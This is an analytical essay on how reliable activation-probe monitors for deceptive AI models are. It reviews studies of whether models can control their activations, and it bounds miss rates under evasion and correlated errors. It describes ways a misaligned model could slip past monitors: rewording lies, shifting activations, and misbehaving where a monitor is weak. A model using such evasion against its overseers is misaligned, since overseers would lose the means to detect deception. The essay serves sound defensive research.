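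Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small Gemma model to write less toxic text. Probes held out of training ended with an AUROC of 0.866 when they used a text classifier to choose the preferred responses, and 0.938 when they used a probe. They ran each condition only once, so the difference could be noise, but a developer should re-measure a held-out monitor's miss rate after training.

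The held-out monitor should also miss different cases than the monitors used in training do. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes this point about detectors in general. If a model has learned to get past one linear probe, a second probe with the same design and training data may miss the same lies.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on a monitor could make misalignment rare enough to outweigh losing the monitor as a test. Suppose half of a developer's models would be misaligned, and a held-out monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A model that passes would then have about a 9% chance of being misaligned. If training on the monitor cut the share of misaligned models to 2%, the developer would be better off even if the monitor became useless, but would need some other way to confirm that the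 share had fallen that far.

### Choosing between models by their scores

MacDermott's 50% figure depends on each new model being an independent attempt. Developers more often test variants of one model, which share most of their data and training methods. The objection in the reply to MacDermott is that even attempts that look different have a lot in common, so each failure should make the developer more pessimistic about the next attempt.

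Take the earlier developer who starts with a 10% estimate of misalignment and has a monitor with β = 5% and α = 1%. Suppose that the variants are either all misaligned or all aligned, and that the developer keeps making new ones until the monitor passes one. If they are misaligned and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of k variants passes is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

| Most variants the developer would try | Chance that a misaligned one passes | Probability of misalignment, knowing only that one passed |
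|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.7% |

If a monitor misses 5% of misaligned models and its misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 misaligned variants goes undetected, even though no one trained against the monitor. Independent misses make it easier to catch a single model that keeps misbehaving, but they increase the risk when a developer tries many variants.

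The last column applies to an outsider who hears only about the final pass. The developer, who also knows about the failures, should be much more worried. After one flagged variant and one that passes, the odds of misalignment are

1/9 × 0.95/0.01 × 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.53,

which is a probability of about 35%. A developer who reports a clean result should therefore also report how many variants the monitor flagged.

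Real selection can be worse than this, because developers can use each score to decide what to change next, which brings the process closer to training on the monitor. MacDermott accepts that people can overfit to a held-out test, but says this is much less of a problem in machine learning than training on the test. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* lists iterating against detectors as a useful way to study methods for removing misalignment. A developer can iterate against one monitor and keep another, with a different design, for a single test at the end.

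### Should developers keep the monitor secret?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which users can easily change, should need to be secret. By this principle, a developer should assume that a misaligned model knows the monitor's design, and measure the miss rate on that assumption.

A probe's weights are the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key, but they are a weaker one because they can't be chosen at random. They have to match the way the model represents deception. Wehner and Fritz found that probes trained on different samples had quite different weights, so some variation is possible. Replacing the weights could defeat a model that had learned to avoid one particular probe, but not one that could suppress the underlying signal, because every probe for deception depends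 on that signal.

Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from checking a monitor's miss rate. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from FAR.AI, calls for laboratories to say more about how they detect deception. It also argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to teach models to hide from probes than from monitors that read their output. One reason it gives is that models use their internal representations for other work, so suppressing those representations tends to reduce capability. If that is right, a monitor could remain useful even when its design is public.

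Developers can publish a monitor's design and error rates while keeping the weights, the exact threshold and the individual verdicts away from the model. This takes little effort and may help, but leaks are hard to rule out. When estimating an upper bound on the miss rate, a developer should assume that the model has information about the monitor's existence, target and general design. The developer should treat the weights as secret only if the verdicts have never influenced training and the model has no access to the monitor's files or its own activations.

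## Can a model change its own activations enough to matter?

Knowing exactly which monitor is in use helps a model only if it can change the monitor's score. It could do this by wording a lie differently. But to tell a lie in specific words, or run a specific command, without raising the score, it would need activation control, which means changing its activations without changing its text.

Researchers test for activation control by holding the model's output fixed and varying something else, such as an instruction. But the instruction can affect activations even without control. If a prompt mentions aquariums, the model's attention mechanism, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, will carry some trace of aquariums into the activations for whatever the model writes next. Much of the dispute since 2025 has been about how to distinguish this carryover, which alone is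 not control, from control.

### Thinking about aquariums

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Both prompts contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain a difference in the results.

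For each word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a user asked about it and subtracted the average for 100 other words. This gave a direction c for the word. The measure was the cosine similarity between c and the activations h on the copied sentence,

cos(h, c) = h · c / (‖h‖ ‖c‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

On average, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Offering a reward for doing so worked about as well as a direct instruction. Remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and their negatives produced a much smaller difference or none, so positive or negative wording alone does not explain the effect. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its ordinary level by the last layer, just before the model chooses its next word, whereas in the Claude 3 models it lasted through that layer. The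 instruction not to think about the word was less effective, and most models still represented it more strongly than usual.

Lindsey suggests that because users often ask models to write about a topic, models need some way to mark one as worth attention. The instruction to think about aquariums probably triggers the same mechanism, so the model may not need to inspect its own state.

### Neurofeedback and the pattern-matching objection

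Lindsey named the concept in the prompt, but a model facing an unfamiliar monitor would have to learn on its own what changes the score. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They used neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it.

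The researchers showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. The label depended on the sentence's score, which was the position of the model's activations for that sentence along a chosen direction. They then told each model to imitate one of the labels. In one version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a random sentence as the model's reply, so the model couldn't choose the words. They measured control with Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores under the two labels divided by the typical spread of the scores.

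The models had some control over their activations in both versions, but much less when the sentences were supplied. Control was stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Directions with a clear meaning, such as the one separating moral from immoral sentences, were easier to control than most directions without a clear meaning. When it could write freely, Llama-3.1-70B sometimes pushed its activations beyond the range that ordinary sentences produce.

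*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) offers a simpler explanation. The model could continue the pattern in the examples, for instance by writing a kind sentence, as anyone who read the conversation could. The objection also applies to the supplied sentences, because the model may plan to write something kind, and that plan may affect its activations even after the researchers overwrite the words. A year before, Lindsey had made the same point about the earlier study and conceded that the aquarium experiment has a similar weakness.

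Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. They told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining that the score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. In some sessions high probe outputs got high scores, in others low outputs did, and in the rest the scores were random. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the session in all three conditions, even when lower outputs scored higher. If the researchers had only rewarded high outputs, they could easily have mistaken this drift for the models controlling their activations.

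Aoki and colleagues compared the two reward conditions in 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and outcome, where the outcome was either the probe's output or the model's own description of the sentence. They found a significant difference in the intended direction in 45, but every effect was small and the pattern was inconsistent. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only six. They reasonably conclude that the models have no reliable control, although 45 out of 120 is far more than chance would normally produce. The models repeated the sentence correctly about 94% of the time, so changes in the text could explain a little of the effect.

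### Separating the writer from the model that is scored

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) resolved part of this dispute by having one model write the sentences while another model's activations determined the score. A model that uses access to its own activations to choose sentences should move its own score more than another equally skilled model can, whereas a model that only spots patterns in the conversation should have no such advantage.

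The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers defined 42 readouts, each a different way of turning activations into a score. Six were probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. The other 36 had no obvious meaning, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next, so a model would struggle to guess them from the text. The middle 98% of a reference set of sentences spanned 100 points on each readout.
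2. They told the writer to make the score as high or as low as possible, and showed it the score after every sentence.
3. They ran matching sessions with random numbers in place of the real scores. Subtracting these sessions removes changes that occur only because the conversation gets longer.
4. They subtracted the result for aiming low from the result for aiming high:

control = (real − random when aiming high) − (real − random when aiming low).

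The last subtraction cancels any effect of real scores that is the same whichever way the model is aiming.

In 168,000 sessions of 20 turns each, five models first wrote freely to try to move their own scores and each other's. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in the intended direction and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, while the other three changed theirs by no more than one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. No model was significantly better at moving its own scores than its results with other models predicted.

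If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed sentences, their scores should have moved whichever model was the writer. The scores did not move with the weaker writers, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Pattern-matching therefore explains at least part of the 24 points, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

The researchers then took away the models' choice of words by inserting the same sentence as the reply for 30 turns, so that sessions with that sentence differed only in the instructions and the displayed scores. They tested ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-27B showed the largest gap between aiming high and aiming low, at 1.8 points. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. So a few models have some activation control in the strict sense, but very little.

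A rough calculation shows how little this would change a miss rate. A gap of 1.8 points means that each instruction moved the score by about 0.9 points on average. Suppose a monitor's scores for guilty cases follow a bell curve with the same spread as the reference sentences, so that one standard deviation is about 21.5 points. If a model lowers all its scores by k standard deviations, the miss rate rises from β₀ to

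β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β₀) + k),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Starting from a miss rate of 5%, a shift of 0.9 points raises it to 5.4%, while a shift of 24 points raises it to about 30%.

Rewording could therefore matter much more than activation control. Ji-An and colleagues expect real evasion to be closer to free writing than to a fixed sentence, because a model can usually phrase a message in many ways. However, the 24-point shift came from a game in which the model could write about anything, whereas a lying model has to convey a particular lie. Rewording also changes the transcript, so a monitor that reads text might notice it.

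### Can a model lower a safety monitor's score?

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence test with monitors for deceptiveness, truthfulness, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. They used eight of the ten models and chose sentences that already scored fairly high, such as false statements for the truthfulness monitor. The monitors' AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.97, and the deceptiveness monitors generally had the lowest.

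On average across the monitors, no model learned to lower the score. Only Qwen3.5-27B scored higher when told to raise the score than when told to lower it. The gap was about one point, and its score rose under both instructions. In three other models, the instruction to lower the score tended to raise it.

Explaining to the models how the score worked rarely helped them change it. On the 42 readouts, the explanation made no difference to the two Qwen models, but Gemma showed a small effect at the end of the session only when it had the explanation. On the safety monitors, Qwen3.5-27B showed an effect only without the explanation.

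The researchers also let the models reason for up to 2,048 tokens before each fixed sentence. Again, no model showed a lasting effect on average, but the results were too noisy to rule out an effect of a few points. Qwen3.5-27B did show a significant effect from the second turn onwards, on the truthfulness monitor alone, when it hadn't been told what the score measured. With so many combinations of model and monitor, one such result could be due to chance, but the test would be worth repeating.

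Over a session, the monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. No model could deliberately change its score for a fixed sentence by nearly as much. For models like these, a long conversation may make a monitor's threshold less reliable than any attempt at evasion would. Misses caused by this drift belong in the baseline miss rate, but a test on short, isolated responses would not reveal them.

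### A benchmark of 25 models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, extended the aquarium experiment to 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while following instructions about ten concepts, such as bread. The benchmark, published in August, combines six measures:

- how much the concept strengthens when the model has to think about it
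- how far it falls below its ordinary level when the model has to avoid thinking about it
- whether four requested levels of intensity come out in the right order
- whether the concept appears in the requested part of the sentence
- whether it strengthens on every type of word
- whether the model can confine it to one requested layer.

The researchers convert each measure to a number p, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They take the geometric mean G of the six numbers and calculate the overall score as

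S = 2G − 1.

A score of 0 means no control and 1 means perfect control. Scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The top score is only about half of the maximum, partly because the formula heavily penalises weakness on any single measure. No model could confine a concept to one layer, and hardly any could push one far below its ordinary level. A model with no control on these two measures and perfect scores on the other four would get only about 0.59, and Llama came close to that limit. The scores are also partly relative, because on three measures "full control" means scoring slightly better than the best of the 25 models.

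Activation control did not increase with capability in the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the oldest and smallest models in the set, while the largest, GLM 5.2, scored 0.271. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post about the benchmark, adds that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. The trend is not consistent across studies. Lindsey also found that less capable Claude models typically showed a larger gap between thinking and not thinking about a word, but Ji-An and colleagues found stronger control in larger models. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in newer models may have moved into subtler forms that their measures miss. If so, the lower scores would not be reassuring.

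The ability grows during training. In two Olmo models, whose developers publish checkpoints from different stages, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pre-training to about 0.38 at the end, then to 0.40–0.42 after the models had learned to act as assistants. As far as the researchers know, no stage trained the models to control their activations. Part of the rise probably comes from the models getting better at following instructions.

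Four kinds of activation monitor usually detected a concept when models were told to think about it, but mostly missed it when models were told not to. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most models only brought the concept back to about the level it has when nobody mentions it. A monitor that finds no sign of a concept the model isn't thinking about is arguably correct. Anyone reading the transcript would also have seen the instruction.

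Knowing which layers a model controls least could help developers design monitors. In 19 of the 25 models, the instruction to think about a concept, such as bread, had its largest effect in the last 15% of the layers. The Llama deception probe reads layer 22 of 80, well before that range. It is unknown whether deception follows the same pattern, but a developer could compare monitors at several depths.

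### Control, or a note about the instruction?

A commenter on the forum post objected that the benchmark may measure how a model represents an instruction. To follow "don't think about bread", a model probably has to keep track of bread as something to avoid. It might store this in a different direction from the ordinary idea of bread, where a probe for bread wouldn't find it. A request to think about bread at intensity 4 could likewise make the model store the topic and the number. The researchers replied that this would still be within the spirit of what they want to measure.

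The mechanism makes no difference for a probe that is already in use, because the score is lower either way. It matters to a developer who can train another probe, because a new probe may be able to find the information if it has only moved.

Six models appear in both the benchmark and the fixed-sentence experiment, and the two tests rank them very differently.

| Model | Benchmark score | Gap between aiming high and low with a fixed sentence |
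|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.456 | Under 0.2 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.402 | Under 0.2 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.249 | 0.4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.175 | Under 0.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.136 | 1.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.072 | Under 0.2 points |

Of the six models, Qwen3.6-27B has one of the lowest benchmark scores but responds most clearly to feedback. Following an instruction about a named concept seems to be a different skill from finding out how to change an unexplained score, so a low result on one test does little to predict the result on the other.

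### Do the models see their own activations?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether experiments like these show that models can inspect their own internal states. They re-examined a task in which Ji-An and colleagues had asked models to predict labels derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, before any layer had processed them, often did as well as the model. When they shuffled the moral labels before training a probe, so that the probe's direction no longer matched any clear meaning, Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

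The researchers also tested the claim that models can notice when someone adds a concept to their activations. Llama-3.1-70B did notice, but it also reported interference when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. When it could choose between the two explanations, it did little better than chance, so it may have noticed only that something was odd.

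Singh and colleagues argue, without rerunning the control experiments, that the results could come from ordinary text generation guided by the examples. This explanation fits the free-writing results, but it doesn't easily account for why three models responded to real scores when the sentence was fixed and most of the readouts had no obvious meaning. These fixed-sentence effects are the best evidence of activation control, although they are also the smallest effects.

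A probe misses a lie whenever its score is too low, whether or not the model used introspection to lower it. Whether models can introspect matters more for predicting what future models could do. If models change their activations using the same mechanisms they use to focus on a topic, they can probably influence only concepts they can identify from the prompt. A model that could inspect its activations might learn to influence a much wider range of monitors.

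### What a model can do untrained, and what training can add

Earlier research cited by Baldelli and colleagues found that models can evade activation monitors when fine-tuned to do so. Tests on models without this fine-tuning measure the ability that ordinary training has produced by accident, so they are the better guide to a model whose training has never involved a monitor. Kowalski and colleagues, however, call their scores minimum estimates because they did not search for the most effective prompts. Targeted training can make a large difference, since models that almost never noticed steering became good at detecting it after training.

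Some fine-tuned models can evade activation monitors, so the way language models work doesn't rule out evasion. This result is more relevant if a monitor's output has influenced training, or if someone else could have fine-tuned the model. In those cases, a developer can't rely on a low activation-control score from a similar model without that history. Kowalski and colleagues recommend measuring activation control in every new generation of models. They also advise developers not to train models on their benchmark or against activation monitors, because this could hide the ability instead of removing it.

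### Harder tests

None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of 2026. The most capable model Lindsey tested was Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, and the later studies used only open-weight models. Baldelli and colleagues tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters in their feedback experiments, and they don't rule out stronger control in more capable models.

The tasks were also short and artificial. Models copied sentences, repeated them or solved isolated problems. An agent, by contrast, might work for hours with tools and would have to keep up any disguise for as long as it misbehaved. The benchmark's concepts were also simple, such as bread and volcanoes. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that a model may represent deception in a more distributed way, which could make that representation harder for the model to control.

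To lie consistently, a deceptive model has to keep track of the truth and of what it has already said. If it weakens that information in its activations to lower a probe's score, it may also lie less well. But if it can store the information in a form that the probe doesn't detect, it may evade the probe and still lie almost as well.

The closest evidence is a test in which Kowalski and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. The extra instruction did not lower its accuracy, which ranged from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept generally stayed more active than usual, although the result for the hardest problems was uncertain. So this model can hold an irrelevant thought with little effect on its performance. A deceptive model would instead have to hide a thought that its task depends on. Researchers could test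 this by giving a model a task it can do only by using the concept it is trying to hide, and measuring whether its performance falls along with the probe's score.

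## How can the miss rate be bounded when these answers are uncertain?

A developer can estimate how high the miss rate could be even without knowing what a misaligned model knows about the monitor or how well it can control its activations. The calculation needs an upper limit on the baseline miss rate β₀, which comes from tests, and another on the evasion probability q, which is mostly a matter of judgement. The method is illustrative and built from standard statistics. No one has measured q, and the inputs to the worked example are made up.

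### A limit on the baseline miss rate

Suppose a developer runs a monitor on 60 cases of known deception, and it flags all of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a monitor that misses 3% of cases would flag all 60 about one time in six.

In general, a monitor with miss rate β₀ flags n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − β₀)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%. For 60 cases,

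(1 − β₀)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so β₀ = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

This is the exact binomial limit. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the limit at about 3/n after n cases without a miss. Here that is 3/60, or 5%, which is close to the exact limit. A single miss among the 60 would raise the exact limit to 7.7%.

Medical tests have the same problem. *Seroprevalence of anti-SARS-CoV-2 IgG antibodies*, a study of school staff, used a blood test with a reported sensitivity of 100%. That figure came from 34 positive samples, and the lower end of its 95% interval was 89.7%, so the test could plausibly have missed about a tenth of cases.

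The limit is only as reliable as its assumptions. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. An assessor can then be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but only if the tests resemble real use and whoever checks the results recognises every failure. Monitor tests may not meet either condition, because researchers can't be sure how closely their test models resemble a truly misaligned one or which statements are lies.

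The cases must also be independent. Sixty lies from one model organism show how well the monitor works on that organism, but they are weak evidence about the next one. In an estimate of how often the monitor would miss a new misaligned model, each organism counts as roughly one case. If a monitor caught all 13 organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained, the upper limit on its miss rate would still be 21%, and even that is too low because they built all 13 from two closely related models.

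A limit of 4.9% would also require a much better monitor than researchers have now, because even the best probe on trained organisms missed most of their denials.

### Adding the chance of evasion

A misaligned model either evades the monitor or doesn't, so the overall miss rate is a weighted average:

β = (1 − q)β₀ + qβₑ,

where βₑ is the miss rate on models that evade. Nobody knows βₑ, but it can't be more than 1. Therefore

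β ≤ (1 − q)β₀ + q.

This bound counts every model that tries to evade the monitor as missed. That is pessimistic, since some attempts would fail and a few might raise the monitor's score, but the bound holds however good the evasion is.

Safety engineers use the same formula. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is confident, except for a doubt x, that a system's failure rate is below y. If the expert can't say how bad things would be otherwise, the cautious assumption is that the system would then always fail. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

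x + y − xy,

which is the bound on β with x in place of q and y in place of β₀. This result can never be smaller than the doubt x. An expert who wants to claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, based on evidence for 1 in 10,000, needs to be 99.91% confident in that evidence.

Doubt still accounts for most of the risk when the worst case is milder. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system with a claimed accident rate of one in a billion. If the claim has a 99% chance of being right, and the rate is at most one in 1,000 if it is wrong, the risk could be as high as one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

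### How the three requirements combine

Suppose the developer assigns a probability of 0.9 that a misaligned model suspects monitoring, 0.3 that it knows enough about the monitor, and 0.1 that it has enough control over its activations. Suppose also that any model that meets all three requirements will evade the monitor.

If the three are independent, then

q = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027,

and the bound is 0.973 × 4.9% + 2.7%, or about 7.4%.

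But the three conditions may not be independent. Of 1,000 misaligned models, suppose 900 suspect monitoring, 300 know enough and 100 have the necessary control. If the 100 with control are all among the 300 that know enough, and those 300 are all among the 900, then 100 models evade, so q is 0.1 and the bound rises to 14.4%. The bound can't go higher with these inputs, because q can't exceed the smallest of the three probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces limits of this kind to Maurice Fréchet, who in 1951 formalised an idea that George Boole had suggested a century earlier.

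The developer can multiply the probabilities if each one is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, but not if they are estimated separately. In the example with 100 evading models, 90 suspect monitoring, a third of those also know enough, and a third of that smaller group also have control, so the product is 0.9 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.1.

One reason to expect the three to rise together is that a more capable model can infer more about how its developer monitors it, work out more about how a probe is likely to behave, and perhaps control its activations better. Suppose the possible misaligned models fall into two groups, with the three requirements independent within each group.

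| | Share of models | Suspects monitoring | Knows enough | Has control | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable | 20% | 100% | 90% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Less capable | 80% | 87.5% | 15% | 1.25% | 0.2% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 30% | 10% | 8.2% |

The overall averages are still 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, but q is now 8.2%, about three times the 2.7% we get by multiplying them. The bound is 12.7%, which is much closer to the worst case than to the independent case.

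It is unclear whether activation control rises with capability, and it did not in the benchmark of 25 open models. But the requirements could be linked in other ways. For example, if a monitor's verdicts influenced a model's training, the model may have learned what the monitor responds to and how to avoid it at the same time. A developer without evidence that the requirements are independent should use 14.4%.

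### Why more tests hardly help

As the number of tests without a miss grows, the limit on β₀ approaches zero, but the bound on β approaches q.

| Tests without a miss | Limit on β₀ | Bound if q = 2.7% | Bound if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.7% | 10% |

When q is 10%, the first 300 tests are worth running, but the next 2,700 add very little. Those extra tests would all be on models that don't evade, so they provide no information about models that do.

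In other industries, experience can gradually remove this kind of doubt. In an example from Bishop and colleagues' 2011 paper, an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is below 0.05%. Before the system has run, the cautious estimate of its failure rate is about 1%. After 50 demands without a failure, the estimate drops to 0.057%, because a system that always failed would have failed by then. This works because someone notices the failures. When a monitor misses a misaligned model, the developer sees no alert, just as they would with an aligned model. A long period without alerts in deployment therefore can't reduce q in the same way unless investigators also look closely at cases the monitor passed.

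### Why repeated checks do not multiply

A developer might run the monitor on three separate occasions. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a misaligned model all three times would be 4.9% × 4.9% × 4.9%, or about 0.01%. But a model that can evade the monitor once can probably do it again. For k checks, the bound is

(1 − q)β₀ᵏ + q.

If q is 10%, the miss rate over three checks can be as high as 10.0%, nearly a thousand times the naive figure. If a developer initially puts the probability of misalignment at 10% and the monitor's false-positive rate is 1%, the probability of misalignment after three silent checks could be as high as 1 in 88, compared with about 1 in 76,000 under naive multiplication.

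Repeated checks can catch fewer lies than expected even if no model deliberately evades the probe. On the trained organisms, the best probe's miss rate ranged from 6% on one to 95% on another. If half of all misaligned models were like the first and half like the second, the probe would miss 50.5% of lies on average. Squaring that average gives a 26% chance of missing two lies in a row from the same model, but the true figure would be 45%, because a model whose first lie is missed is probably one whose lies the probe usually misses.

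Doctors who repeat a test run into this too. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, discuss repeating a stool test for bowel cancer. A test that detects 90% of cancers would detect 99% over two rounds, but only if the results were independent. If β₁ and β₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of cases that both tests miss is

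β₁β₂ + ρ√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂)).

If two tests each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both tests miss 5.5% of cases, instead of the 1% expected if the misses were independent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect. When the two tests' results are positively related, the second test is less sensitive among people the first one missed.

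A second test of a different kind usually adds more information than repeating the first. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends a different test because repeating the same one under the same conditions may not give an independent result. For an activation monitor, the second check might be a review of the model's actions or a search of its files and logs for evidence of harm. A model that evades the probe wouldn't automatically evade these checks.

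Two monitors that look different can still miss the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) finds a similar convergence among AI monitors as they become good enough to use, and warns against assuming that the benefit of combining them will last.

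A developer can measure part of this overlap directly. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* points out that, when the right answers are known, repeated tests show how far their results depart from independence. For monitors, this means comparing the fraction of known lies that both miss with the product of their individual miss rates. The result would apply only to lies like those tested, and would be weak evidence about a model that tries to evade both monitors.

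### A model that chooses when to act

A monitor's average miss rate on test cases may not hold for a misaligned model, because the model's misconduct may be spread across situations differently from the test cases. For example, if a monitor misses 1% of bad actions in nine kinds of situation and 41% in a tenth, and the tests cover all ten equally, its average miss rate is 5%. A model that misbehaves only in the tenth kind of situation will escape detection 41% of the time, without changing its activations.

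This raises the baseline rather than q, which covers only models that change what the monitor reads. A model would need some idea of where the monitor is weak to do this on purpose, but it could also happen by accident if the best opportunities for misconduct were in situations the developer had rarely tested.

One solution is to use the miss rate in the worst situation instead of the average. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a paper on attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, defines a monitor by its worst-case miss rate so that its guarantees hold whatever strategy the attacker chooses. However, measuring a worst case takes far more tests. Sixty tests spread over ten situations leave six in each, and six successes in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. With a baseline of 39% and q at 10%, the bound is 45%. Lowering the limit to 4.9% in every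 situation would take 60 tests in each, or 600 in all, and the developer would still have to think of the right situations.

A model can also behave normally until someone certifies it as safe. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite amount of testing can rule out such a system. Only a monitor that keeps running after release could catch it.

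### Estimating misses from two monitors

All of these limits depend on test cases with known answers. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, but their method, capture-recapture, doesn't require known answers. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two monitors watch the same deployed agents, and investigators confirm that every flag was correct. The first monitor flags 40 cases of misconduct, the second flags 30, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The first monitor therefore caught 20 of the 30 cases that the second one found, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, its 40 flags imply a total of

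40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two monitors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different cases between them, so they both missed an estimated 10.

The estimate requires the monitors' catches to be independent. If some cases are easy for both monitors and others are hard for both, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* compared five imperfect tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, without treating any of them as always correct. A model that assumed independence predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. This discrepancy was detectable because five tests produce 32 possible combinations of results. Two monitors produce only three counts, and the method needs all three to estimate the total, so none are left to check the assumption.

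Cases that evade both monitors are a worse problem. If the example had 40 more such cases, the counts would stay at 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate would still be 60. But there would now be 100 cases, and both monitors would have missed 50 of them. Capture and recapture can show that a pair of monitors is missing more than the developer thought, but a low estimate doesn't show that the pair misses few cases. When the two monitors tend to catch the same cases, the estimated number of misses is better read as a minimum.

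### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

Economists handle problems like this with a general method called partial identification. They report every answer consistent with the data and the assumptions they can defend, instead of adding assumptions until the data give a single answer.

Manski's basic example is a survey in which some people don't respond. The overall share who would answer "yes" is a weighted average of the share among people who responded and the share among those who didn't. The survey measures the first, but the second could be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer is a range as wide as the proportion of people who didn't respond. A bigger survey won't narrow the range, because it also adds more people who don't respond.

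Models that evade the monitor are like people who don't respond to a survey. If q were 10% and unlimited testing showed that β₀ was exactly 4.9%, the overall miss rate could still be anywhere from 4.4%, if the monitor caught every evading model, to 14.4%, if it caught none. The range is 10 percentage points wide, the same as q.

Researchers often avoid such a range by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. For a monitor, this would mean that it catches evading models as often as it catches the models in the tests, which is hard to believe when evading models are trying not to be caught. A weaker assumption can be more reasonable. For example, if experiments gave good reason to think that the monitor catches at least half of evading models, the upper limit would fall from 14.4% to 9.4%.

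Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible miss rates but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off that Manski (2003) calls the law of decreasing credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. A developer can therefore report the widest range first and then show how much each added assumption narrows it. People who disagree about the assumptions can then still agree on the widest range.

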